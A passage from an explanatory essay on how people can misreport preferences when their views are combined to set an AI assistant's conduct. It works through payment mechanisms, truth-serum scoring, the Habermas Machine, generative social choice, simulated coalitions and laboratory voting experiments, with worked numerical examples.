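Dina's false ranking now backfires. By placing 1 above 4, she raises the limit for the reply at 1 from 20% to 40%, and the probability of the reply at 7 drops from 33% to 29%. Kim and colleagues prove a bound that would limit the reply at 7 to 40%, her and Emil's true share, even if the two lied together.

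In the worst case, the bound loosens to (w + 1)/2 for a group with share w of the population, so a group with 30% might raise its favourite to 65%. Kim and colleagues point out that their axiom limits how over-represented a group can become, but does not rule out an individual gaining by lying. The axiom also applies only to favourites, so it does not cover a group that lies to get its second choice.

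They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and simulated the manipulation. When one group lied, it gained 6.1 percentage points on average under standard RLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of their method that leans somewhat towards popular films. But people preferred the most proportional version's choices to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choices.

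### Charging people for their influence

Payments allow exact strategyproofness even when the rule counts how much people care. The usual method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose a developer must choose between a reticent style and a critical one. Reticence is worth €30 to Ana and €20 to Ben, and criticism is worth €25 to Dina and €15 to Emil. Reticence wins by €50 to €40.

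Without Ana, criticism would have won by €40 to €20. Her report therefore costs the others €20, so she pays €20. Without Ben, criticism would have won by €40 to €30, so he pays €10. Dina and Emil did not change the result, so they pay nothing. If Dina claims that criticism is worth €60 to her, it wins, but she must pay the €35 that the others lose, when criticism is worth only €25 to her. Her report affects whether criticism wins but not the price she pays if it does, so she has no reason to misstate her value.

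The developer could pay each of the four a €40 fee and deduct any charge from it instead of sending a bill, as long as the fee doesn't depend on what the person reports. Collusion is harder to fix. If Dina and Emil each claim €60, criticism wins by €120 to €50. It would still have won if either one had been left out, so neither pays anything.

Sun, Chen and colleagues adapted such charges to language models in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024). Several parties with different preferences share a fine-tuning service, and each reports a reward model. The provider trains the model to maximize the total reported value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sun and colleagues show that if the provider charges nothing, the parties gain by misreporting in most circumstances, and that suitable charges make honesty a dominant strategy. To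 calculate the charges directly, the provider must work out what it would have trained without each party, which could mean one extra training run per participant. That might be practical for five companies but hardly for a thousand members of the public.

A developer could also train a neural network to set both the outcome and the payments. An and Du review research that does this for auctions. The training penalizes *regret*, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting:

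regretᵢ = max over v′ of uᵢ(v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ),

where vᵢ is the participant's true value, v₋ᵢ stands for the other reports, and uᵢ is the participant's benefit after payment. To measure regret, a program has to search for the best lie. An and Du warn that the search can miss it, so a system may look strategyproof in training and fail against a more determined liar.

### Weighting raters by their record

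Hao and Duan, in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), reward accurate raters with future influence instead of money. Raters give feedback over many rounds, and the system raises or lowers each rater's weight according to their past accuracy. If the system simply averages the feedback, its accumulated shortfall relative to the most accurate rater can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Hao and Duan prove that under their scheme raters answer truthfully and the shortfall grows only in proportion to √T.

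Weights can reward honesty if they penalize errors in a suitable way, such as by squared error. Suppose Ana believes a reply has a 70% chance of turning out to be the better one, and her weight falls in proportion to her squared error. Her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 100%.

All this assumes that there is an accurate answer and that the system can eventually compare reports with it. Both assumptions are reasonable if raters are judging whether some code will run. If they are judging how readily an assistant should moralise, Ana and Emil can disagree and both be accurate about what they want. A developer who used the majority's view as the standard would gradually silence Emil for disagreeing and give him a reason to imitate the majority.

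### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

Some schemes reward honest opinions by comparing them with other people's answers. They rely on people's own views affecting their beliefs about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of the public want an assistant to volunteer moral criticism, and considers the two equally likely. Gita wants criticism, so she treats her own view as evidence for the higher figure and expects 50% of others to agree with her. Hana doesn't want it, and expects only 33% of others to want it.

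Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. The developer uses each person's answer to predict another participant's, and pays more for a better prediction. If Gita honestly says yes, the developer predicts a 50% chance that the next person will say yes too, which matches her belief. If she lies and says no, the developer predicts 33%, which she considers too low. She expects a squared error of 0.25 if she is honest and 0.28 if she lies, so honesty should earn her more. The drawback is that the developer must know in advance what each answer implies about other people's answers.

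Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes this requirement by asking participants for their predictions as well. Each person gives an answer k and estimates what fraction yⱼ of people will give each possible answer j. Their score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is the fraction of people who actually gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and α is a positive number that the developer chooses. The second part rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and it works like this when everyone is honest:

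| Actual share who say yes | Score for answering yes | Score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

Gita thinks the 60% case is three times as likely as the 20% case, so she expects a score of 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. Hana thinks the 20% case is twice as likely as the 60% case, so she expects 0.05 for no and −0.28 for yes. Each expects to score higher by answering honestly. A rare opinion can also score well if it is more common than people thought.

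Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in large groups if everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because the proof assumes that everyone else is honest. If everyone swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, their scores would stay the same. *Truth in surveying* (2012) describes a similar weakness in another scheme, whose payments add up to zero. Participants could agree on a false pattern of answers and all answer according to it.

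Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum on more than 2,000 research psychologists in a survey published in 2012. They asked about questionable practices and promised to donate to charity on each respondent's behalf. They told some respondents that the donation would be larger if the scoring system rated their answers truthful. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%. On several other questions the groups barely differed. The results suggest that the incentive made some people more candid, but respondents were relying on the researchers' description of the scoring and probably did not work out which answers would score best. They also had nothing to gain from the survey's overall result, unlike people helping to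 set an AI's rules.

### When the outcome matters more than the score

A truth score gives Dina a reason to be honest but doesn't remove her reason to lie, so her answer depends on which reason is stronger. Suppose each point between the assistant's level of moral criticism and her peak is as bad for her as losing €100, and a false answer lowers her expected score payments by €3. In the original group of five, writing 10 instead of 6 brought the average 0.8 points closer to her peak, which is worth €80 to her, so she will lie. In a group of 1,002, the same exaggeration moves the average by 0.004 points, which is worth 40 cents, so she will tell the truth.

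A large crowd and a modest payment therefore work well together. With many people answering, each gains almost nothing by lying, but many other reports would still serve them almost as well as an honest one. The payment gives them a definite reason to be honest.

This fails for people who care about more than their own assistant. If Dina believes that 100 million users each lose one cent for every point the assistant is off, she values a point at €1 million, and her 0.004 points are worth about €4,000. The developer would have to raise the payments more than a thousandfold to deter her. Campaigners and people with strong moral convictions are likely to reason this way, and they also have the most reason to misreport. It is therefore correct to object that truth scores work only on people who care more about the score than about the AI's conduct, but most participants in a large consultation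 may be such people.

Charging people for influence avoids the problem in principle, because the charge rises with the harm that a report does to others. But Dina would have to state a moral conviction as a sum of money and be able to pay it.

### Whether to pay for moral opinions

Developers already pay many of the people who rate their models, and a flat fee for time raises few objections. It lets people take part who couldn't afford to do it unpaid, and it doesn't depend on their answers. A bonus for honesty does depend on what they say, but it can keep sincere participants from losing influence to people who know how to game a rule. Charging for influence can also protect a minority that has a great deal at stake but would be outvoted under simple majority rule.

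The strongest argument against such charges is that €30 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. If Ana is wealthy and Dina is not, Ana can outbid her while caring less, and the result looks much like buying votes. Giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend would avoid that, but the proof that honesty is best relies on people valuing what they pay with. If the tokens had no other use, people would lose nothing by spending them and would exaggerate again.

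Payment may also weaken the motives that make people honest. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres in Israel began fining them for it. The parents seem to have felt less obliged to be on time once they could pay for the extra care. Similarly, participants who would have answered a moral question conscientiously might, if paid, look for the answer that pays best.

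Truth scores can also penalize members of moral minorities for sincere answers. Prelec's proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population. Someone from an isolated religious community may start with different beliefs, and can lose money if their sincere answer proves even rarer than others predicted. Telling that person they had scored badly for "truth" would be wrong and insulting. A developer could limit the damage by paying a flat fee for the opinion and a bonus only for accurate predictions of other people's answers, which can be checked, but that bonus gives nobody a reason to be honest about their own opinion.

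## Free-text statements: how AI mediators use them and what simulations show

In most of the methods so far, people give a number, a ranking or a choice between two replies. In some newer systems, they write what they think, and a language model turns the texts into a common statement. Gibbard's results apply to essays as well as ballots, so these systems cannot be expected to make sincerity a dominant strategy. Which insincere texts benefit their writers depends on what the system does with the text at each step.

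### From opinions to a first statement

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each participant spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second, smaller model, the *personalised reward model*, predicts from each person's text how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements. The participants then rank these themselves, and the same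 voting rule picks one for them to criticise.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dina and Emil write about how readily an assistant should offer moral criticism, and their peaks are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. If Dina writes as though her peak were 10, her text affects both the drafts and the prediction of how she would rank them.

The simulated vote limits what Dina gains by exaggerating. If one draft would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, the Schulze method picks it. When people prefer drafts closer to their own peak, that draft is the one closest to the median peak, Carla's 5. Suppose the model writes drafts at every tenth of a point within half a point of the average opinion. Sincere texts produce drafts from 4.3 to 5.3, and the draft at 5 wins. With Dina's exaggeration, the drafts run from 5.1 to 6.1, and the draft at 5.1 wins. Under plain averaging, the same lie moved the outcome from 4.8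 to 5.6. If Emil also writes as though he wanted 10, the lowest draft is at 5.5, and it wins.

Claiming to feel strongly has little effect on this vote, because the rule uses only the order in which the drafts are ranked. An earlier version of the machine instead combined predicted strengths of agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this approach may be more open to people who greatly overstate their likes and dislikes. One formula the earlier researchers tried considered only the most dissatisfied participant, as MaxMin-RLHF does, so it gives people a similar incentive to misreport. Strong language could still affect the current machine's drafts, because the model that writes them receives the full text.

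An invented red line can also affect the outcome by changing what the drafts contain. Suppose four of the five want users to be able to switch moral criticism off. Emil mildly dislikes the idea but writes that he could never accept it. Any draft with the switch would beat the same draft without it by four votes to one, but participants can't vote for the switch if the model leaves it out of every draft. Generating 16 drafts reduces this risk. Even if Emil's text led the model to omit the switch nine times out of ten, at least one of 16 independent drafts would include it about 81% of the time. But drafts that one model writes from the same opinions probably aren't independent, and the 2024 system did nothing to diversify them beyond excluding exact duplicates.

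Hiding a willingness to compromise can pay when opinions do not fall on a single scale. Suppose seven people are considering drafts A, B and C:

| Number of people | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | B, A, C |
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2, so A wins. If the first three people write as though they liked A less than C, C appears to beat A by 5 to 2, while B still beats C by 5 to 2. The majorities then form a circle, and the Schulze method in effect disregards the narrowest, A's win over B, and picks B. All three people have to hide that A is their second choice, because if only two did, A and B would tie. They also have to get the reward model to infer a complete false ranking from a few paragraphs, which is harder than writing one on a ballot.

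When participants rank the machine's statements themselves, they can misreport their preferences as in any other election. The developers also trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants, so in a system that kept learning this way, a false ranking could affect the model's predictions about later participants.

### Critique and revision

After seeing the winning statement, each person privately writes a critique. The machine then drafts new statements from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and holds another simulated vote. The participants rank the new statements, then choose between the winning revision and the first statement. In three sets of groups, they chose the revision 64% to 68% of the time.

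Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority views. They converted each text into a position between "agree" and "disagree" on the question and estimated how much the group statement reflected each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, but 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers attribute the increase to criticism from the minority of first statements that appealed to the majority.

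If that is right, people gain more influence by objecting than by approving. Suppose Carla is happy with the first statement but expects Ana and Ben to complain that it allows too much criticism. She could invent the opposite complaint to try to keep the statement from changing. She can also now tell from the first statement roughly where the group stands, whereas she wrote her opinion without seeing anyone else's. But the 0.36 figure is an average over people who had no evident reason to pretend, so it doesn't show that her trick would work. The machine might also respond differently to an objection that conflicts with the critic's original opinion.

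The critique stage can also undo the effect of a lie. If Emil's false red line kept the switch out of the first statement, the other four can ask for it in their critiques.

### Writing for a model

Participants never see each other's opinions or critiques. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that this privacy may make people readier to share their true feelings, since nobody will judge them. It also prevents anyone who knows Emil from pointing out that he accepted the switch last week. Face-to-face discussion does not rule out such tactics either. The 2024 paper lists the strategic adoption of extreme views among the weaknesses of meeting in person.

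A participant can also choose wording for its effect on the model. The developers have published the human feedback they used to train the Habermas Machine, so someone with technical skill could train a similar reward model and test many versions of an opinion on it. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would help people whose rankings the model predicts wrongly, but it would also show a strategist which wording worked. They note that some people may learn to manipulate the result through repeated use even without such a display.

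Misreading can also give an honest person a reason to exaggerate. Language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. If Ana wants 2 but the reward model tends to read her as wanting 4, she may have to misstate her view and write like someone who wants 0 to get the ranking a correct reading would have given her.

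Unequal skill at slanting matters even when everyone slants. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people who report numerical opinions to a platform and are worse off for departing from their true views. In equilibrium, each person exaggerates their distance from the consensus, and those who can lie more easily do so by a larger factor. Suppose a platform averages the five reports, and only Dina can lie and doubles her distance. She reports 7 and the consensus is 5, the same as if her true 6 had been counted twice. If all five could lie equally easily, each would exaggerate by the same factor and the consensus would return to the sincere 4.8, provided the scale had no upper or lower limit. The distortions also cancel if the people best able to lie hold typical opinions. The model covers numbers rather than essays, but it suggests that people who are good at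 advocacy, or who have a good AI to write for them, could count for more than others.

None of the Habermas Machine's guarantees concerns honesty. Its developers chose a voting rule that is *independent of clones*, so several nearly identical drafts do not split the vote. The 2024 paper says that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. The 2026 paper says that the system assumes sincere input, and the paper calls for research into what rational strategic behaviour would look like, including deliberate attempts to break the system.

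### Slates of statements and personal stand-ins

Generative social choice produces several statements instead of one compromise. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) collected free-text opinions from 100 people and reduced them to five statements. A language model estimates how much each person would agree with a given statement and writes new statements that many people are likely to support.

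Their method guarantees *balanced justified representation* if the model's answers are accurate. With 100 people and five statements, it assigns 20 people to each statement. The slate violates the condition if, for some rating level θ, at least 20 people would all rate another possible statement at θ or higher while each rates their assigned statement below θ. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the condition to statements of different lengths, so that popular opinions get more of the available space. It also allows for errors by counting a group's complaint as valid only if the group is d times the usual size and its members' ratings fall short by more than b.

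These conditions on representation can reward people for hiding what they agree with. Suppose 30 people agree with a statement in favour of safety warnings. Ten of them also agree with a statement against moral lectures, as do ten others. If everyone is sincere, the slate can leave out the statement on lectures, because some of its 20 supporters are content with the one on warnings. If the ten who like both hide their support for warnings, each statement appears to have 20 supporters who like nothing else, so the slate must include both, and the ten get two statements they agree with.

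If a model represents one person and that person gives it a slanted answer, it can repeat the slant in every later vote. Such models may also misread some people more than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes tests of how well six language models predicted people's choices between policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models were more accurate for younger, liberal and more educated participants, and they sometimes gave different answers when the order of the options changed.

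The thesis also describes stand-ins for 138 Swiss lawmakers, which draw on the lawmakers' past votes and speeches. A lawmaker can't easily change twenty years of records for one consultation, but the records are already partly strategic, since votes can reflect party discipline. Accuracy again varied. The correlation between the stand-ins' ratings of party press releases and ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party.

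AI representatives could also make strategic misreporting easier. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes them because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) extends AI-assisted deliberation to AI safety. Instead of stating their view, an owner could tell a representative to get the best result and leave the tactics to it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) provides a way to test whether models can work out such tactics. Its elections are small enough for a program to try every possible ballot, so researchers know whether a dishonest ballot would get the voter a better result and can check whether the model finds it.

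### A simulated coalition

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated organised groups in another kind of free-text system. People vote for or against a proposal and can submit reasons, which others can endorse. There are too many reasons for anyone to read them all, so the system shows each voter 20 submissions from each side. It ranks submissions without interpreting their text, by adding each one's endorsements to a share of the endorsements of any submissions it links to, whether to support or rebut them.

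The size of that share depends on the weights. Under *flat* weights, a new submission gets the same credit for a link however many people assert it. Under *author-normalised* weights, the system multiplies that credit by the number of different people who assert the link, divided by the number who have voted on that side. Suppose a submission links to one with 40 endorsements and 500 people have voted on that side. Ignoring a constant factor, the link is worth 40 under flat weights. Under author-normalised weights, it is worth 0.08 if one person asserts it and 2 if 25 people do.

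Each run had 1,000 simulated participants and 30 standard reasons per side. The main measure, *completeness*, is the share of each side's reasons that appear in the lists voters see. With no attackers, it averaged about 0.815. The researchers then added coalitions of a tenth or a quarter of the participants. In the basic attack, every member posted separate submissions that repeated the same two reasons and linked to the most popular submissions.

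To get round the normalised weights, members could instead form groups that each posted one submission per side and jointly endorsed it and its links. Syed and colleagues tried six group sizes on two proposals about basic income and basic resources, with both coalition sizes and both kinds of weights, for a total of 4,800 runs:

| Members per group | Submissions by the larger coalition | Completeness, coalition of a tenth | Completeness, coalition of a quarter | The same with flat weights |
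|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.609 | 0.373 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 188 | 0.644 | 0.425 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 97 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.755 | 0.612 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.754 |

The third and fourth columns use normalised weights. In groups of 50, attackers who made up a quarter of the participants reduced completeness only from 0.815 to 0.759. Syed and colleagues conclude that coordination is "strictly counterproductive" for the attackers.

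That conclusion depends partly on the normalisation, because members have a reason to sign one another's links only if the system discounts links that one person asserts. Under flat weights, a lone member's link already gets full credit. The result therefore applies to only one way of getting round one defence. But normalisation does not explain why joint signing weakened the attack, since completeness rose with group size under flat weights too. A simpler explanation is that larger groups post fewer submissions. Moving from single members to groups of 50 multiplied the average number of people behind each link by 3.4 but cut the coalition's submissions by a factor of 25, which left more room in the lists for everyone else's reasons.

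In the most damaging attack, all members also coordinated by repeating the same two reasons and linking to the same targets. When a quarter of the participants posted and linked just as often but gave varied reasons, completeness fell only to 0.753, so most of the harm came from repetition. A campaign could produce this pattern by giving supporters two talking points and asking each to post them separately. Normalised weights reduced the harm from the coordinated attack but did not eliminate it. Lists drawn at random scored 0.444, better than the ranked lists' 0.373, because the coalition could inflate the endorsements that the ranking used. The ranked lists did better for voters who read only the first five submissions, covering 32% of the reasons instead of 19%.

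Completeness also doesn't fully measure the coalition's success. The simulated participants never change their minds, so the runs show which reasons people would see, not whether the coalition would win the vote. A campaign might consider it a success to get ten well-endorsed submissions onto everybody's screen, even if voters still saw most of the other reasons. In another simulated attack, members got their submissions seen by linking them to popular ones, and completeness did not measurably change. The simulations also assume that nobody can create fake accounts.

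The figures do not apply directly to the Habermas Machine, where each person submits one opinion and has one predicted ranking, so nobody gains votes by posting more.

### What simulated participants cannot show

A simulation can show the effects of a particular lie, but its designer decides who lies and how. Syed and colleagues describe their agents' behaviour as a model of participants, not as evidence about them. A developer therefore cannot learn from the runs how many people would join a coalition, whether they would think of repeating two reasons, or whether they would feel uncomfortable doing it.

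Language models that imitate particular people do not fill this gap reliably. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with a model that started from that person's answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on how Shao counted. When people and models were both scored by the answers they submitted, the model groups' rate of full agreement was 34 percentage points higher in one mode and 44 points higher in another. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, while the models almost always posted. Models that agree too readily could make a mediator look better than it would be with people, and this test does not show that models would lie as often as people or in the same ways.

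The Habermas Machine experiments used real people, but the resulting statements did not decide any policy, so participants had little to gain by slanting what they wrote. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

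## Laboratory voting experiments: do people exaggerate when it pays?

To tell whether someone has misreported, a researcher must know what that person wants. In laboratory experiments, researchers know this because they assign the preferences themselves. Each participant receives a number, a ranking or a division of money, and earns more the closer the group's decision comes to it. Anyone who reports something else has misreported, and the researcher can work out whether doing so earned them more.

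### Averaging on one scale

Theorists disagreed about how far people would exaggerate their votes when the outcome is the average of all votes. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested this by having participants vote on the quantity of a public good. Puppe and Rollmann describe those results as consistent with their own experiment, in which many people understood that voting for the extreme was to their advantage.

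*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) shows how people learn to exaggerate. The experiment, run at the University of Milano-Bicocca, put 168 students into groups of 21. Each student received a number from 0 to 20 and then reported a number in the same range. The outcome was the average report, and each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and their assigned number. Everyone did this 25 times. The instructions never mentioned voting, so that feelings about elections wouldn't affect the results.

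For students assigned 0, 10 or 20, the sincere report and the best strategic report are the same. Of the other students' reports, 44% were exactly at the end of the scale on the student's own side, and between 8% and 9% were exactly sincere. Counting reports that were one point off raises these shares to about 49% and 15%, which leaves more than a third that fit neither description.

People exaggerated even though they had little to gain. A student with a 9 who reports 0 moves the average by 9/21, or about 0.43 points, which is worth 6 cents if the researchers draw that round for payment.

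When students knew that the group held every number from 0 to 20 once, those with numbers near the ends of the scale reported an extreme 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those near the middle. Students in the middle did not expect a different average from everyone else. But a student assigned 9 can't be almost certain that the average will be too high, as a student assigned 2 can, and has to tell a bigger lie to report the extreme.

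Students exaggerated much more as they gained experience. In the first five rounds, when they did not see the outcomes, only about a quarter of reports were at the extreme. The researchers then showed the outcome after every round and let students keep the same number for five rounds at a time. Among students who did not know how the numbers were distributed, the share of extreme reports rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. It fell when they received new numbers, then climbed to 60%. They seem to have learned partly what worked for a particular number, and only partly the general principle. Knowing the distribution did not change the overall share, but students who had taken a course in game theory exaggerated more.

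De Sinopoli and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 84 more students, with the median as the outcome. Honesty was now the best strategy, but only about 20% of reports were exactly sincere, and experience did not raise that figure. Most of the other reports were on the same side of the previous outcome as the student's own number. For example, a student with a 6 who had just seen a median of 10 might report 3, which has the same effect as reporting 6 unless the next median falls below 6.

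Such lies usually leave the liar no worse off, but together they can make the median very sensitive to a single mistake. If 21 people sincerely report the numbers from 0 to 20, one each, and one of the lower ten then writes 20 by mistake, the median moves from 10 to 11. If the lower ten all report 0, the upper ten all report 20 and the middle person reports 10, the same mistake moves the median from 10 to 20. This may be why the median outcomes in Milan were much less stable than the averages. In a consultation, one participant who misunderstood the question, as Ben did, could have the same effect.

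### Discarding the highest and lowest reports

Figure-skating judges' scores and some financial benchmarks use a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme reports. This protects against manipulation less than many people believe, because it stops a lone exaggerator but not a pair like Emil and Dina, who gained by both writing 10.

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, studied what happens when everyone reasons this way, looking for equilibria in which no group of participants could all gain by changing their reports together. Unless the developer trims all the way to the median, everyone whose peak differs from the outcome still reports one end of the scale. The outcome is again the median of the true peaks and some fixed votes. For five people on a scale from 0 to 10, the fixed votes are 2, 4, 6 and 8 under plain averaging, and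 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 if the developer discards the lowest and highest reports.

Trimming can therefore make the result more extreme. In an example adapted from the paper, the participants' preferred outcomes are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5. If they answer strategically, the outcome is 4 under averaging, 3.3 under trimming and 2.5 under the median.

Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students at the University of Cyprus, who played 80 rounds in groups of five on a scale from 1 to 100. Everyone could see the others' assigned numbers and watch their reports change until time ran out. The table gives the average distance between a person's report and their assigned number:

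| Rule | Person in the middle | The two next to the middle | The two at the ends | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.0 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 14.3 | 23.6 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| Median | 2.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 | 12.5 |

Discarding two of the five reports barely reduced misreporting. Using the median reduced it a lot, but mainly for the person in the middle, whose number decided the outcome. The two people at the ends misreported about as much as they did under averaging, probably because their exact reports hardly ever mattered.

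The outcomes followed the same pattern, differing from the sincere result by an average of 8.5 points under averaging, 9.4 under trimming and 2.3 under the median. These differences are probably larger than a random group would produce, because the researchers chose sets of numbers for which the rules should give different results. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), reports that trimming raised the average payoff but reduced the lowest payoff.

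### Dividing a budget

When people vote on a single scale, they can easily guess which lie would help them, since they only have to exaggerate towards their own side. Puppe and Rollmann made this harder by asking groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. The 120 participants, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, made 2,880 decisions. In half of the groups, the money was divided according to the average of the members' answers. The other groups used the normalised median, which scales the median answers for the three projects so that they add up to 100.

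Each group played three sets of peaks, first for five rounds in which participants knew only their own peak, and then for three in which they knew everyone's. A participant earned 2 euros in a round if the outcome matched their peak exactly, but only 1.05 euros if the group spent two units on the wrong project, so a small improvement in the outcome could be worth a lot.

| | Average | Normalised median |
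|---|---|---|
| Exactly sincere reports | 6% | 19% |
| Outcomes that matched the sincere outcome | 0 of 288 | 39 of 288 |
| Average payoff per round | 33 cents | 39 cents |

Under the averaging rule, when people knew only their own peaks, the share of sincere reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding one position in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. Overall, 36% of reports matched the equilibrium exactly, usually by putting all the money on one project.

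Participants did much worse when the best lie was counterintuitive. One participant wanted to give 30 to the first project, 15 to the second and 55 to the third. In equilibrium, the others' exaggerations already push the third project above 55, so this person's best report puts all 100 on the first, even though the third is their favourite. In the set of preferred allocations that included this one, only 11% of reports matched the equilibrium. But 28% were the best reply to the previous round's results, so some people found good lies by reacting to results without working out the whole game.

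In two of the four sets of peaks, one participant could gain by lying under the normalised median, but nobody found the profitable lie. In the other two sets, one participant's peak was the median for every project, and nobody could gain by lying if the rest were honest. These two sets produced 37 of the 39 sincere outcomes.

Many people still misreported. When participants knew one another's peaks, those in the decisive positions reported honestly 42% of the time and the rest 19%. About 60% of all reports under this rule would have been best replies if everybody else had been honest, so much of the misreporting could not have hurt the person who did it. Some participants said afterwards that, when nobody knew anyone else's peak, they had misreported to irritate the others.

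The normalised median still gave people higher payoffs than averaging, although for these peaks the two rules lead to the same outcomes in the equilibria that Puppe and Rollmann expected people to find. This is probably because a mistaken report always moves an average but often doesn't move a median. Reports also stayed closer to people's true peaks under the median than under averaging, which would have made the median less fragile than in Milan.

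### Rankings and the fear of a worse result

Under the Borda count, a lie can backfire, as Dina's could once Carla lied in response. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied how people handle that risk. They put 144 people into committees of three, where each member awarded 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to choose among four options. One member ranked the options a, b, c, d and knew that the other two ranked them b, a, c, d and c, b, a, d.

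If everyone is sincere, option b wins with 10 points, and option a gets 9. The informed member can make option a win, and earn an extra 1.50 euros, by submitting the ranking a, d, c, b, which cuts b's total to 8. But c also has 8 points, so if another member unexpectedly ranks c higher than they should, c may win, leaving the informed member 1.80 euros worse off than if b had won.

In Kube and Puppe's experiment, only 11% of informed members in one version and 17% in another submitted a ranking that would have secured a win if the others had voted sincerely. When members could also see the votes the others had already cast, the manipulation rate among those able to change the result rose to 50% and 52%. Changing the payoffs so that a lie made earnings less equal had no clear effect.

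Members who avoided the risky lie were not always honest. When they knew only the others' preferences, 47% of informed members ranked b, their second choice, first to make sure of an acceptable result. This lie would also mislead a developer, because it makes the expected winner look more popular than it is.

Uninformed members had no information to exploit, but about a quarter of their rankings were also insincere. To test whether these people were trying to obstruct an informed member, Kube and Puppe ran another experiment with 96 people, none of whom had inside information. The share of insincere rankings among people with the same preferences hardly changed. Kube and Puppe suggest that people who come to take part in an experiment find it hard to just state their preferences.

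### Why people misreport when honesty is best

In the Milan experiment, four in five reports under the median rule were insincere, even though no lie could do better than the truth. The economist Shengwu Li proposed one explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). He calls a choice *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative. If a procedure has several steps, the comparison starts at the first point where the two choices differ. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

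The median fails this test because the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty. If Dina reports her true peak of 6, the other four might all report 0, and she gets 0. If she reports 10, the others might report 2, 4, 6 and 8, and she gets exactly 6. To see that she should be honest, she has to compare her options separately for each possible set of the others' reports. Someone who doesn't reason case by case may never notice that lying can't help.

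Li tested the idea with groups of four who took turns, in random order, to receive a prize. In one version, everyone submitted a ranking beforehand and a computer chose for them. In the other, each person picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came. Both versions are strategyproof, but only the second is obviously so. More than a third of the games with rankings ended differently than they would have if everyone had been honest, compared with fewer than one in ten of the games where people picked in turn.

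Random dictatorship is obviously strategyproof if the developer draws the participant first and asks only that person to choose, but the developer then learns only one person's view. Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that no way of arranging the questions makes median voting obviously strategyproof. When preferences are single-peaked, the obviously strategyproof rules that adopt an outcome whenever everyone likes it best let one person choose and allow the others only to block choices that are too extreme.

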